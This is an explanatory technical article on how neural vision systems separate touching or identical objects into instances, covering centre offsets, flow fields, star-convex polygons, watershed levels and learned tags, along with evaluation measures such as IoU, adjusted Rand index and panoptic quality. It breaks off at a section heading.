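# How Neural Vision Systems Group Pixels into Objects, and How Those Groupings Can Be Read and Checked

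## What a system must solve to tell objects apart

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding a few numbers for colour, and nothing in the grid marks where one object stops and the next begins. Computer vision systems that count cars, steer around pedestrians or follow one player through a match have to work this out from the numbers. They do so by grouping, which means assigning pixels, or larger pieces of the image, to individual objects. Neural networks now do most of this work, and some produce groupings that are easier to inspect than others. Some networks express the grouping as geometry, for instance as an arrow from every pixel to the centre of its object, which anyone can draw over the photograph to check. Others encode it in learned vectors whose entries have no stated meaning, so a researcher has to decode the vectors before comparing the grouping with the image.

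### One photograph, four tasks

A photo shows two cars of the same model and colour, parked nose to tail with their bumpers touching. Image classification only has to label the whole photo "car". Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. Here every pixel is labelled correctly, but the two cars form a single "car" region, so the labels can't be used to count them. Instance segmentation treats each car as an instance, meaning an individual object rather than a class, and produces a separate mask (a set of pixels) for each one.

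*Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) defines the combined task as giving every pixel a class and an instance number. Where the bumpers of two cars meet, neighbouring pixels might be labelled (car, 1) and (car, 2). The instance number has no role for sky or road, since all the sky counts as one segment. The format also forbids overlapping segments, which ordinary instance segmentation allows.

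Tracking in video requires number 1 to stay with the same car from frame to frame. An association is the decision that a current detection and one from a moment ago belong to the same instance. *Video Panoptic Segmentation* (2020) extends the one-label-per-pixel format to video in this way. If a lorry passes in front of the two cars and they reappear, their paint can't be used to tell them apart, only their earlier positions and motion.

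### The binding problem

*Feature binding, attention and object perception* (Treisman, 1998) describes the binding problem as the question of how perception selects the separate features of objects and combines them correctly. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses the term for the inability of existing networks to combine, flexibly and as the situation demands, information that is spread across the network.

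Their example is a red apple beside a green pear. Suppose a network has one unit for red, one for green, one for apple and one for pear. All four are active, but they would be just as active for a green apple and a red pear, so the code records the features without recording which colour belongs to which fruit. Two identical silver cars reveal a different problem. No colour can be assigned to the wrong car, but the active "silver" and "car" units don't record that there are two cars.

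Treisman's evidence came largely from visual search. *Attention and binding in visual working memory* recounts that people find a target quickly when a single feature sets it apart, but slowly when only a combination of features does, as with a blue square among red squares and blue triangles. She concluded that attention binds features together. Some neural networks have a mechanism called "attention", but the name alone doesn't show that it, or anything else in the network, binds features in this way.

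Binding must also persist over time. Greff and colleagues give the example of the game of cups and balls, in which a player follows one of three identical cups as they move around. The player cannot use appearance to tell which cup is which.

### Cues in the image

To separate objects, a system needs cues in the pixels that indicate where the boundaries are. In the early twentieth century, Max Wertheimer and other Gestalt psychologists developed a list of grouping principles for human vision. Five of these principles matter most here.

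Proximity joins things that lie close together. In an evenly spaced grid of dots, people alternately see rows and columns, as *Accentuation and Attention* describes, but they find diagonals hard to keep seeing because diagonal neighbours are farther apart. Similarity joins things that look alike. If each row of a grid contains one kind of element, people see the grid as rows, as *From Grouping to Coupling* illustrates. Continuity joins pieces of edge that follow one smooth line. *Disambiguating Multi–Modal Scene Representations Using Perceptual Grouping Constraints* states the rule that neighbouring pieces of a contour should be nearly in line or lie on a common circle, and that a sharp bend starts a new group. Closure makes fragments of an outline, such as the dashes of a dashed circle, look like one closed shape. *Perceptual Grouping of Closed Contours Is Disrupted* adds that the viewer's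 interpretation of the scene can interfere with closure. Convexity favours regions that bulge outward, so an egg-shaped patch looks like an object and the dented region around it looks like background.

The cues conflict on the two cars. Proximity and similarity favour one object, since there is no gap and the paint matches. Convexity favours two, because the joint outline dips where one car's bonnet meets the other's boot. If a lamp post stands in front of one car, the car's two visible pieces no longer touch, and similarity, which was misleading in the first case, correctly joins them. Greff and colleagues think a fixed, hand-written measure of similarity between pixels has little chance of coping with this variety, and the field now mostly learns the measure from examples.

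### Labels that mean nothing

A system that learns from labeled examples must deal with instance labels such as "instance 1", which, unlike class labels such as "car", have no meaning outside a single photograph. De Brabandere, Neven and Van Gool (2017) explained in *Semantic Instance Segmentation with a Discriminative Loss Function* that the usual training objective for semantic segmentation does not carry over to instance segmentation because the number of instances varies from image to image and because it does not matter which label each instance gets, as long as the labels differ.

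Suppose the annotator numbers the left car 1 and the right car 2, and the network outputs the reverse. The grouping is perfect, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts every car pixel as wrong. With ten cars, there are 3,628,800 equally good numberings. If annotators number the cars in no consistent order, a pixel's correct label may be 1 half the time and 2 half the time. A network that gives label 1 probability p then has an average loss of −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = ½. Training therefore pushes the network towards giving both labels equal probability at every car pixel, which leaves the cars ungrouped.

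One remedy is to score pairs of pixels instead of individual labels. Renumbering the objects doesn't change whether two pixels lie on the same car, and *Learning to Cluster for Proposal-Free Instance Segmentation* (2018) uses this relation as its training signal. *Deep Variational Instance Segmentation* (2020) uses a similar method, with a loss on the difference between two pixels' labels. *Pixelwise Instance Segmentation with a Dynamically Instantiated Network* (Arnab and Torr, 2017) keeps the ordinary loss but renumbers the annotator's masks before each comparison to match the network's output as closely as possible.

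### Why identical objects get identical outputs

Even with the labels repaired, convolutional networks, a common kind of vision network, have a difficulty that no training can remove. They apply the same small filters at every position in the image. In idealised form, they are translation-equivariant, which means that shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount and changes nothing else.

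Such a network computes a vector F(u), called an embedding, at each pixel u. F(u) depends only on the pixels inside some window around u, and the network applies the same function g to every window, so F(u) = g(window around u). Suppose u is on the door handle of the left car and v is at the same spot on the right car. If the two windows contain the same pixel values, then F(u) = g(window around u) = g(window around v) = F(v), whatever the network's weights are.

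Novotny, Albanie and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-convolutional Operators for Instance Segmentation*, call this the convolutional coloring dilemma. Methods that group pixels by their embeddings need the distance between embeddings to be small within an instance and above some positive margin between instances. For the two door handles, that distance is zero. The researchers also trained a network on a synthetic image of identical dots in a regular grid, then clustered the embeddings, giving the clustering algorithm the true number of dots. The clusters were nearly random. When they added each pixel's coordinates to its embedding, the clustering separated the dots almost perfectly.

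The argument applies only to labels that must differ between copies. A convolutional network can still detect both cars by giving the same output, "an object is centred here", at two places. A later step can then tell the cars apart by reading off the two places, so information about position enters at that step.

Context can also distinguish identical objects. When two identical cars stand side by side, the left one has a car to its right and the right one has a car to its left, so a window that extends beyond the car contains different pixels for each. Novotny and colleagues acknowledge that most networks have windows nearly as large as the whole image and that exact replicas are rare in photographs. Still, to separate identical objects, a network needs information beyond their appearance. A transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every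 other, usually receives a position code with each patch. Without these codes, it would give two identical patches identical outputs however much of the image it took in, because the exchange treats the other patches as an unordered collection.

### Parts, wholes and disagreements that are not errors

So far "the object" has meant the car, but it could also mean the wheel or the whole row of parked cars. Greff and colleagues point out that philosophy, linguistics and psychology have no agreed general definition of an object, and that the useful grouping depends on the task. For example, it helps to treat a stack of chairs as one object when moving it to another room, but counting the chairs requires treating each one separately.

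Annotation rules have had to allow for more than one correct object at the same point. *Segment Anything* (2023), which introduced a model that returns a mask for whatever point a user clicks, includes guidelines for the people who judged its masks. If the click lands on a logo printed on a container, a mask of either the logo or the container is valid. If it lands on a lizard, a mask that covers both the lizard and a bird is an error. The model offers three masks per click, for subpart, part and whole. *An unsupervised approach towards promptable defect segmentation in laser-based additive manufacturing* (2023) applied the model to images of pores in printed metal and found that its highest quality estimates tended to go to the whole-object masks, which covered the entire metal surface and were useless for finding pores.

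A system that returns a wheel instead of a car may be correct at a finer level of detail, but one that joins one car's boot to another car's bonnet is wrong at any level. Human annotators disagree in both ways. In one street scene that Kirillov and colleagues show, two annotators agree that they are looking at a car, but one splits it into two cars. In another, the division is ambiguous.

### Two measures of agreement

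Intersection over union (IoU) compares two masks by dividing the number of pixels they share by the number of pixels in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that share no pixels. Suppose the two cars cover only four pixels each, side by side in a row of eight, and a system assigns one of the right car's pixels to the left car. The left mask then has five pixels, four of them correct, for an IoU of 4/5 = 0.80. The right mask has three of its car's four pixels, for an IoU of 3/4 = 0.75.

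IoU requires first matching each predicted mask to a car. The Rand index avoids this by looking at pairs of pixels. It is the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, meaning that both put the two pixels in the same group or both put them in different groups. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) notes that the index equals 1 whenever the groupings are identical except for how the groups are numbered. However, groupings can agree on many pairs by chance. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives an example of two random groupings of 29 items with a Rand index of 0.677.

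The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The standard version defines chance as shuffling the members among groups while keeping the group sizes fixed, as Gates and Ahn (2017) explain in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*. The random groupings of 29 items have an ARI of −0.014. The calculation for the eight pixels follows.

- There are 28 pairs. The true grouping joins 6 + 6 = 12 of them, and the prediction, with groups of five and three, joins 10 + 3 = 13.
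- Both join 6 + 3 = 9 pairs.
- Chance would give 12 × 13 / 28 ≈ 5.57, and the maximum in the formula is the average of 12 and 13, which is 12.5.
- ARI = (9 − 5.57) / (12.5 − 5.57) ≈ 0.49.

The table compares this prediction with three others for the same cars. Its last column shows panoptic quality, a measure that Kirillov and colleagues proposed. A predicted mask matches a true mask if their IoU is above 0.5. The score is the sum of the matches' IoUs divided by the number of matches plus half the number of unmatched masks, both predicted and true.

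| Prediction | Best IoU, left and right car | Rand index | ARI | Panoptic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct groups, numbers swapped | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One pixel on the wrong car | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Right car cut into two halves | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Both cars merged | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The measures disagree about which of the middle two predictions is better. A one-pixel error is large in an example with so few pixels. On full-size cars it would barely affect the scores, but the prediction that cuts a car in half would still have an ARI of about 0.75. A prediction can therefore have a fairly high ARI even if it splits an object.

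Much work on learning objects without labels uses foreground ARI, a variant that leaves out all background pixels. *SPOT* (2023) showed that this can make the score badly misleading. On Pascal, a standard collection of photographs, a single mask covering the entire image scored 49.9 out of 100, the highest in the comparison. Many such photographs contain only one or a few objects, and where there is only one, a single mask cannot group the foreground wrongly. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) still reports the measure, together with overlap scores, and states that it does not penalize errors confined to the background.

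Perfect agreement is also the wrong standard, because people do not reach it themselves. Kirillov and colleagues compared different people's labels of the same street scenes and found a panoptic quality of 69.7 per cent on Cityscapes and 57.5 per cent on Mapillary Vistas. On a third collection, ADE20k, one well-trained annotator labelled the same images twice, six months apart, and the two sets of labels scored 67.1 per cent against each other. Each sample had only 30 to 64 images. The scores also reflect wrong classes and missed objects, as well as differences in how people divided the images, so they do not measure grouping alone.

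### Three questions for any mechanism

A score compares outputs, and two systems with the same score can reach it by quite different means. Three questions bring the difference out.

What carries the grouping? It may be an arrow at each pixel, an embedding, or a pattern of attention between patches.

The rule that turns a network's output into objects, called the readout, is part of the grouping mechanism. For example, if the readout joins all pixels whose embeddings lie within some distance of each other, increasing that distance can merge two cars into one object without any change to the network.

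A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's frozen internal values, may tell the two cars apart with high accuracy from information that no later layer uses. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change those values and see whether the output changes too.

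## Grouping by predicted centres, directions and distances

The idea of an arrow from each pixel to its object's centre goes back to Hough voting, which predates deep learning. In Hough voting, each small piece of evidence in an image counts as a vote for where an object might be. A wheel counts as a vote for a car centre slightly above it and to one side, and a headlight as a vote for a centre further back. A program adds up the votes on a grid, reports an object wherever many of them land on the same spot, and groups the parts whose votes landed there.

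Papandreou, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *PersonLab*, write this count as a formula. Their network finds people in photographs by looking for 17 points on the face and body, such as the nose, elbows and ankles. For each kind of point k, it estimates at every pixel xᵢ the probability pₖ(xᵢ) that such a point lies within R = 32 pixels. It also predicts an offset Sₖ(xᵢ), the horizontal and vertical step from the pixel to that point. The vote count at position x is

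hₖ(x) = (1 / πR²) · Σᵢ pₖ(xᵢ) · B(xᵢ + Sₖ(xᵢ) − x)

The vote of pixel i lands at xᵢ + Sₖ(xᵢ). This point rarely coincides with a pixel, so the function B shares the vote among the grid positions around it. A disc of radius R contains about πR² pixels, so the count at a nose is about 1 if the probability is 1 throughout the disc around it and every offset is exact.

### Centre offsets, step by step

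*Panoptic-DeepLab* (Cheng, Collins and colleagues, 2019) reduced the scheme to one point per object, the centre of mass of its pixels. It finds the centres with a separate output rather than by counting votes, and uses the offsets only to assign pixels to centres.

The network therefore has three outputs: a class for every pixel, a heatmap that should peak at each object's centre, and an offset o(p) for every pixel p. The heatmap's training target has a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 8 pixels at each true centre. Training penalises each offset by its absolute error in each coordinate, but only at pixels that lie on objects. A fixed procedure then turns the three outputs into masks.

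1. Find the peaks of the heatmap. A location counts as a peak if no value in the 7-by-7 window around it is higher. The program drops peaks scoring below 0.1 and keeps at most 200.
2. Set aside the pixels with a background class, such as road or sky.
3. For each remaining pixel p, compute the vote p + o(p) and assign the pixel to the centre Cₖ that makes ‖Cₖ − (p + o(p))‖² smallest.
4. Give each object the class that most of its pixels have.

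Only the three outputs are learned, so anyone who has them can work out by hand why a given pixel ended up in a given object.

Offsets also avoid the problem of identical copies. The matching door handles of two identical cars can both have the offset (12, 4), but their votes land in different places because the handles are at different positions.

### A pixel on the border

Suppose two small cars stand nose to tail, with centres at (20, 25) and (34, 25). A pixel at (27, 25) lies on the left car's bumper, midway between the centres. Its correct offset is (20 − 27, 25 − 25) = (−7, 0).

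If the prediction is wrong by (a, b), the vote lands at (20 + a, 25 + b). Its squared distance is a² + b² from the left centre and (a − 14)² + b² from the right one. The b² cancels, so the pixel is still assigned to the left car when a² < (a − 14)², or a < 7. The offset can be wrong by almost 7 pixels towards the right car, and by any amount upwards, downwards or to the left, provided that no third car is nearby.

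| Predicted offset | Vote | Distance to left centre | Distance to right centre | Pixel goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−7, 0) | (20, 25) | 0 | 14 | left car |
| (−2, 0) | (25, 25) | 5 | 9 | left car |
| (−7, 10) | (20, 35) | 10 | 17.2 | left car |
| (1, 0) | (28, 25) | 8 | 6 | right car |
| (7, 0) | (34, 25) | 14 | 0 | right car |

The margin is half the distance between the centres, and it is the same for every pixel of the left car. Border pixels are still harder because the network has to locate exactly where the correct offset jumps. The next pixel, at (28, 25), belongs to the right car and needs the offset (6, 0), which differs by 13 pixels from the correct offset of its neighbour in the left car.

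A plot of votes puts a dot at p + o(p) for every object pixel and marks the detected centres. If the offsets are good, the dots form two tight clusters. A dot at (25, 25) lies in the gap between them, which shows that its offset is poor. The finished mask would not show this, because the pixel was still assigned to the correct car. A dot at (28, 25) also lies in the gap, but its pixel was assigned to the wrong car. A dot at (34, 25) is harder to identify as an error because it lies in the middle of the right-hand cluster and looks like any other vote for that car. To find the error, someone has to draw the offset as an arrow over the photograph and see that it starts on the other car's bumper.

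We should expect dots in the gap when the image doesn't settle which car a pixel belongs to. If the two cars are equally likely, the correct horizontal offset is −7 or 7 with equal probability. Any prediction t between those values has an expected absolute error of ½(t + 7) + ½(7 − t) = 7, so the training penalty is the same wherever in the gap the vote lands. If one car is even slightly more likely, the expected error is smallest at that car's centre, so a tight cluster of votes is weaker evidence of certainty than it looks.

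### Missed, doubled and shared centres

Accurate offsets don't help if the centres are wrong. Suppose the heatmap has no peak at (20, 25). All the left car's votes still land there, but the rule assigns every pixel to the nearest detected centre, which is now (34, 25), so the cars merge. The error is easy to see in the plot of votes, which shows a dense cluster with no centre in it.

A doubled centre does less obvious damage. The 7-by-7 window reaches three pixels to each side, so a false peak at (24, 25) can survive alongside the true one at (20, 25). The dividing line between them is at x = 22, so votes that stray more than 2 pixels to the right of the true centre are assigned to the false one. Without the false peak, they could stray up to 7 pixels and still be assigned correctly.

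Two objects can share a centre, as when a plate sits in the middle of a round table. The visible part of the table is a ring whose centre of mass lies under the plate. Pixels of both objects should vote for the same point, where the heatmap can have only one peak, so even perfect predictions merge the two objects. Their different classes don't prevent this, because the heatmap doesn't distinguish between classes, and the majority rule labels the plate as table. Even if the centres were two pixels apart, the window would keep only the higher peak.

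Occlusion causes much less trouble. If a lamp post hides the middle of a car, pixels in the two visible pieces can still predict the same centre, even if that centre lies on the lamp post. The procedure doesn't require an object to be in one piece or assume anything about its outline. Size is harder to deal with. Cheng and colleagues show a road crossing that their network broke into several small instances, which they attribute to the large variation in scale. Methods that first find a box around each object can rescale its contents to a standard size, whereas an offset has to span the full distance in the image from a pixel to its object's centre.

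### Seventeen votes per pixel

*PersonLab* mostly avoids the problem of shared centres by using 17 points on each person instead of one. If a parent stands behind a child, their centres may coincide, but their noses and ankles rarely do. For every pixel on a person, the network predicts the offset to each of that person's 17 points, which takes 34 numbers. Many other methods also compute a vector for every pixel, but Papandreou and colleagues object that such vectors are usually difficult to interpret. The vector in *PersonLab* gives 17 positions in the photograph, such as the predicted position of the nose of the person the pixel lies on.

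The program has to list the people in the image before it can assign pixels to them. It starts from the strongest peak in any of the vote counts, often a point on the face, and follows another set of predicted offsets from one body point to the next until it has a whole skeleton. Then it moves to the next strongest peak, skipping any that lies within 10 pixels of the same body point on a person it has already found.

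The program then measures how far each pixel's 17 predicted positions are from the matching points on each skeleton. It averages these distances, giving more weight to body points that are probably present, and divides the result by the person's size, defined as the square root of the area of the box around the skeleton. The pixel is assigned to the person if the final value is at most 0.25. For someone who fills a box of 100 by 400 pixels, the size is 200, so the predictions may be off by up to 50 pixels on average. A pixel may be assigned to two people or to none. If the program misses a person, it therefore leaves pixels unassigned, whereas the nearest-centre rule would have added them to someone else.

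Here too, long offsets are less accurate than short ones. The program partly corrects them by moving to the predicted position and reading a new offset there, closer to the target. This raised average precision, a standard detection score, by 2.2 points overall and by 9.1 points for large people. The approach also requires annotators to mark the 17 points in the training images, and it works only for people, since another class, such as cars, would need its own list of points.

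### Scoring the link between two parts

The skeleton can also come from a field of directions. Cao, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Realtime Multi-Person 2D Pose Estimation using Part Affinity Fields*, start with unconnected detections, such as three elbows and three wrists, and must match each wrist to its elbow. Detecting the midpoint of each forearm as well, and accepting any link that has a midpoint halfway along it, can produce false links in a crowd. Suppose three elbows are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (20, 0), with their wrists 20 pixels below them. The false link from the first elbow to the third wrist, at (20, 20), would be accepted because halfway along it is (10, 10), the midpoint of the second person's forearm.

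A part affinity field stores a direction at every pixel along the limb. On a forearm, the field L is a vector of length 1 pointing from elbow to wrist, and elsewhere it is zero. To score a link between candidates d₁ and d₂, the program moves along the straight line between them and measures how well the field agrees with the line's direction:

E = ∫₀¹ L(p(u)) · (d₂ − d₁)/‖d₂ − d₁‖ du, where p(u) = (1 − u)d₁ + u·d₂

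For a true forearm in the example, the agreement between the field and the line is 1 everywhere, so E = 1. If the forearms extend 2 pixels to each side of their midlines, 40 per cent of the false link's length lies on one forearm or another. The link crosses them at 45 degrees, which gives an agreement of 0.71 there, so E ≈ 0.4 × 0.71 ≈ 0.28. The program then picks the set of links with the highest total score, allowing each elbow and each wrist only one link. It does this separately for every kind of limb, then joins links that share a body part into a person.

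The method assumes that limbs are roughly straight and that the body is a known tree of parts. If a hip goes undetected, the knee and ankle below it lose their connection to the trunk. The training target causes a different problem when limbs overlap. Where the forearms of two people cross, the target is the average of their directions. If they cross at right angles, each true link scores only 0.5 at those pixels, and if they point in opposite directions, the average is zero. A perfectly trained network would reproduce these low scores. *OpenPose* (2018), a later paper on the method, defines the target in the same way.

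### Following a flow to its end

Cellpose, a program for outlining cells in microscope images, moves each pixel to the cell's centre in small steps, rather than in the single jump that an offset gives. *Omnipose* (Cutler, Stringer and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cellpose computes its training targets by simulating heat that spreads from a source at the cell's median pixel position. The target at each pixel is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction in which the temperature rises fastest. Because the heat spreads only inside the cell, the vectors can lead around a bend.

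To find the cells, the program moves each cell pixel a short way along its arrow, looks up the arrow at the new position and repeats. Pixels that end up in the same place, called a sink, form one cell. *3D cell nuclei segmentation based on gradient flow tracking* had already separated touching nuclei by following flows in this way, but it got the flows by smoothing the image's brightness gradients instead of using a neural network.

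Errors have different effects here than they do with offsets. If pixel (27, 25) lies on the edge of a cell centred at (20, 25), its correct arrow is (−1, 0), and about seven steps take it to the sink. Even if the predicted arrow is off by 60 degrees, the pixel still moves into its own cell, where the arrows of other pixels lead it the rest of the way. If the arrow points right instead, the pixel moves into the neighbouring cell, and the arrows there lead it to the wrong sink. A pixel whose own arrow is correct can also end up at the wrong sink, because a false sink in the middle of a cell captures every pixel whose path passes through it.

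Cellpose fails on long bacteria because it predicts false sinks. Cutler and colleagues tested it on about 19,500 annotated cells and counted surplus and missing masks. The largest quarter of the cells accounted for 83 per cent of these errors. When they inspected the flow fields of badly segmented cells, they found several sinks in a single elongated cell, and Cellpose had segmented each one as a separate cell.

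The researchers suspect that a few distorted training examples spoil the predictions for long cells in general. In a strongly curved cell, the median position can lie outside the cell. Cellpose then moves the centre to the nearest pixel on the boundary, which distorts the arrows around it. This happened in 2.2 per cent of their training cells, and in another 9.6 per cent the centre was inside but close to the edge. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing those examples and retraining.

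Omnipose, their replacement, does not use a centre. Its network predicts each pixel's distance to the nearest boundary and a flow that points in the direction in which that distance increases, towards the cell's midline. Pixels that followed this flow all the way would collect in thin, broken fragments along the midline. The program therefore multiplies each step by 1/(t + 1), where t is the number of steps already taken, and then groups pixels that are still close together. Omnipose did much better on long cells, but it also changed the training procedure. Applying only the new readout to Cellpose's flows brought a modest gain, so the rest of the improvement came from the new outputs and the new training combined.

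### An outline from every pixel

*Cell Detection with Star-convex Polygons* (Schmidt, Weigert and colleagues, 2018) introduced StarDist, which predicts a complete object outline for each pixel. The network predicts the distance from the pixel to the edge of its object in 32 evenly spaced directions. For the pixel at (24, 25) in a round nucleus of radius 7 centred at (20, 25), it should predict 3 to the right, 11 to the left and about 5.7 both up and down. Joining the 32 end points gives the outline as a polygon.

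The network predicts roughly the same polygon at every pixel of the nucleus, so the program has to choose one. The network also predicts a score for each pixel that grows with its distance from the background. If the centre scores 1, the pixel at (24, 25) scores 3/7, or about 0.43. The program keeps the polygon with the highest score, deletes those that overlap it too much and repeats this with the polygons left. This step, known as non-maximum suppression, favours polygons predicted near the middle of an object, which tend to be the most accurate.

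The shapes must be star-convex, meaning that at least one point inside can be joined to every part of the edge by an unobstructed straight line. Nuclei usually are. A horseshoe is not, because a ray from one arm stops at the inner edge before reaching the other arm, and neither is the ring of table visible around a plate. An occluder also breaks the condition, since each ray ends at the first pixel of a different object. *Star-convex Polyhedra for 3D Object Detection and Segmentation in Microscopy* (2019), which extends the method to volumes, therefore recommends it for objects that star-convex polyhedra represent well.

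Even when every predicted distance is exact, the polygon can fit a star-convex object poorly. For example, a straight rod 100 pixels long and 6 wide might lie along one of the 32 directions. From its midpoint, one ray reaches each end, but the neighbouring rays, 11.25 degrees away, hit the long sides only about 15 pixels from the middle. Beyond those points the polygon narrows to a point at each end, so it covers only about 65 per cent of the rod.

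Coarse outlines lower StarDist's scores on easier shapes too, when a close match is required. Schmidt and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its overlap with the true cell (IoU) exceeded a threshold, and divided the number of correct detections by the total of correct, false and missed ones. On real nuclei, StarDist had the highest score of four methods at a threshold of 0.5 (0.864) and the lowest at 0.9 (0.119), which means it finds and separates cells better than it traces their outlines.

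Everyday objects are much harder. In *Straight to Shapes*, Jetley, Sapienza and colleagues (2016) trained a detector to predict shapes as 256 radial distances from one centre, chosen for its clear view of the edge. At an overlap of 0.7, its mean average precision was 6.5, against 15.0 for a learned code of only 20 numbers. The difficulty seems to lie in predicting the distances rather than in the star-convex condition, because the distances themselves could reproduce the true masks with an average error of 0.06, against about 0.125 for the learned code. Jetley and colleagues found that a little noise in the distances distorted a shape beyond recognition, whereas the learned code preserved details such as a bicycle's wheels.

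When StarDist makes a mistake, it either misses a cell or draws a plausible but incorrect outline. Schmidt and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that produce masks with holes and ridges. But for someone checking the output, an incorrect outline that looks like a nucleus is harder to notice than a ragged one.

### Distance levels and a single cut

The classical watershed method treats an image as a landscape and floods it from its lowest points. It builds a dam wherever water from two basins would meet, and these dams become the object boundaries. On ordinary images this produces far too many regions, because every small dip in brightness becomes its own basin.

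*Deep Watershed Transform for Instance Segmentation* (Bai and Urtasun, 2016) trains a network to produce a landscape with one basin per object. For each pixel, the first half of the network predicts the direction away from the nearest boundary of the pixel's object. Where two cars touch, the pixel at (27, 25) should have the direction (−1, 0) and its neighbour at (28, 25) the direction (1, 0). Assigning a border pixel to the wrong car therefore gives an error of 180 degrees, the largest possible. The second half converts the directions into 16 levels. Level 0 covers the background and everything within 2 pixels of a boundary, and higher levels lie further inside an object.

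The readout cuts away the lowest levels and treats each connected region that remains as an object. It then widens the regions to make up for the lost border. The cut removes about 2 pixels along each boundary for people and bicycles, and about 4 for cars and other large vehicles.

Because the method doesn't use centres, a plate and a table can have the same centre without being merged, and the method can in principle handle long or curved objects. It assumes that an object is in one piece and reasonably wide throughout. A person less than about 4 pixels wide in the image disappears in the cut, and a car that narrows to less than about 8 pixels behind an obstacle splits in two. Bai and Urtasun report that a street sign's pole split a vehicle in their results and that their method could not join the pieces. Predicting each pixel's offset to the vehicle's centre could have joined them.

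They also describe the opposite error, in which the line of low levels between two objects has a gap, so the objects form one connected region. A few bad pixels can merge two whole cars this way, whereas with centre offsets a bad prediction at one border pixel affects only that pixel. A map of the levels therefore needs checking along the lines between objects, where errors do the most harm.

In Bai and Urtasun's system, the cut plays no part in training. *The Power Watershed as a Differentiable Segmentation Layer* (Akl, Najman and Talbot, 2026) makes a form of watershed the network's last layer, so that training adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors in the final grouping. On images of nuclei, this raised the F1 score for whole objects, which penalises both missed and false ones, from 0.656 with a plain connected-region readout to 0.795. The same network followed by a separate, carefully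 tuned watershed did equally well. The gain over connected regions therefore came from the better readout, and training through the watershed mainly removed the need for tuning.

### Distance and boundary maps without instance labels

All the networks described so far, except perhaps the simplest, learned from images with each object marked separately. Such labels are scarce in kidney pathology, where public datasets mostly have semantic masks, which merge touching tubules of the same kind into a single region. In *MORI-Seg*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to train a network to separate these objects using only these masks.

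They started from RTMDet-Ins, an existing instance segmentation network, and gave it three extra tasks during training.

- **Distance map.** For each pixel, the network predicts its distance x to the edge of its region, scaled so that the deepest point has the value 1. The target is (e³ˣ − 1)/(e³ − 1), so a pixel halfway in has a target of only 0.18. This flattens the noisy zone near the edge and makes the core stand out.
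- **Boundary map.** The target is a thick band along the edge of each region, made by enlarging the region, shrinking it and taking the difference.
- **Pixel vectors.** The network also learns a vector for each pixel, similar within a region and different between neighbouring regions.

The targets treat each connected region in the semantic mask as one object. Where two tubules of the same kind touch, the boundary map therefore has no band between them, and the distance map is computed from their merged shape. Any ability to separate them must come from elsewhere, presumably from the many isolated tubules in the training images, which show what a single tubule looks like.

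Zhao and colleagues trained their model on one collection and tested it on 66 slides from another, in which experts had outlined individual structures. Its mean average precision was 0.389, against 0.317 for RTMDet-Ins without the additions and 0.354 for the next best method. A classical watershed applied to semantic masks scored 0.070. Results varied widely by structure, from 0.611 for glomerular capsules to 0.152 for small capillaries, and two other methods did better on arteries (0.214 against 0.198). The distance map alone gave 0.372, the boundary map alone 0.376, and the two together 0.389. Without a measure of spread across training runs, little can be concluded from the difference between the first two scores.

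These scores cover isolated structures as well as touching ones, so they don't measure how often the network splits a merged pair correctly. The paper's evidence of correct splitting is a set of example images.

MORI-Seg also differs from the other methods by using its geometry only to train the network. Zhao and colleagues then remove all three extra outputs, and RTMDet-Ins produces its masks in the usual way. This keeps the network as fast as before, but a pathologist who doubts a particular split has no distance or boundary map to look at.

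## Grouping by learned vectors and phases

Other networks give each pixel a code, and a clustering program then turns the codes into groups. Training rewards these networks only for giving similar codes to pixels of the same object and different codes to pixels of different objects. A code therefore has no correct value, unlike an offset, which anyone can work out from the annotator's masks.

### One number per person

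The simplest code is a single number, called a tag. *Associative Embedding* (Newell, Huang and Deng, 2016) trains a network to find the body joints of several people in a photograph and give each joint a tag. Suppose it tags an elbow 1.0, one wrist 1.1 and another wrist 3.0. The first two tags are close, so the program assigns that elbow and wrist to one person and the other wrist to someone else.

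The numbers themselves carry no information. Tags of 6.0, 6.1 and 8.0 would give the same two people, and so would −1.0, −1.1 and −3.0. A joint tagged 1.0 in the next photograph has no connection with the elbow in this one. The reason is the training loss, which contains only differences between tags in the same image:

L = (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ (h̄ₙ − hₙₖ)² + (1/N²) Σₙ Σₙ′ exp(−(h̄ₙ − h̄ₙ′)² / 2σ²)

Here N is the number of people, hₙₖ is the tag of person n's joint k, and h̄ₙ is that person's average tag. The first part (pull) draws each person's tags together. The second part (push) shrinks towards zero as two people's averages move apart. In the example, the averages are 1.05 and 3.0. The pull part, before division by N, is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and with σ = 1 each comparison of the two people adds about 0.15 to the push part. Adding 5 to every tag changes neither value. The annotator's arbitrary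 numbering doesn't affect the loss either, because the loss never compares a tag with an instance number.

To assemble people, the program starts with joints around the head and torso and works outwards to the limbs. It matches each new joint to the person with the closest tags, favouring confident detections, and starts a new person if no tag is close enough. Newell and colleagues include no check on anatomy or distance, so a wrist tagged 1.05 on the far side of the photograph can join the elbow tagged 1.0. A part affinity field would give that link a score near zero, because most of the line between the two joints crosses pixels where the field is zero. With tags, the only sign of the error is an implausibly long arm in the result.

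The method can also group pixels into whole objects, although Newell and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. The program builds a histogram of the tags of all foreground pixels, treats each peak as one object and assigns every pixel to the nearest peak. For poses, they found that a tag of one number per joint was enough and that longer tags brought no significant improvement.

### Pull, push and a guarantee

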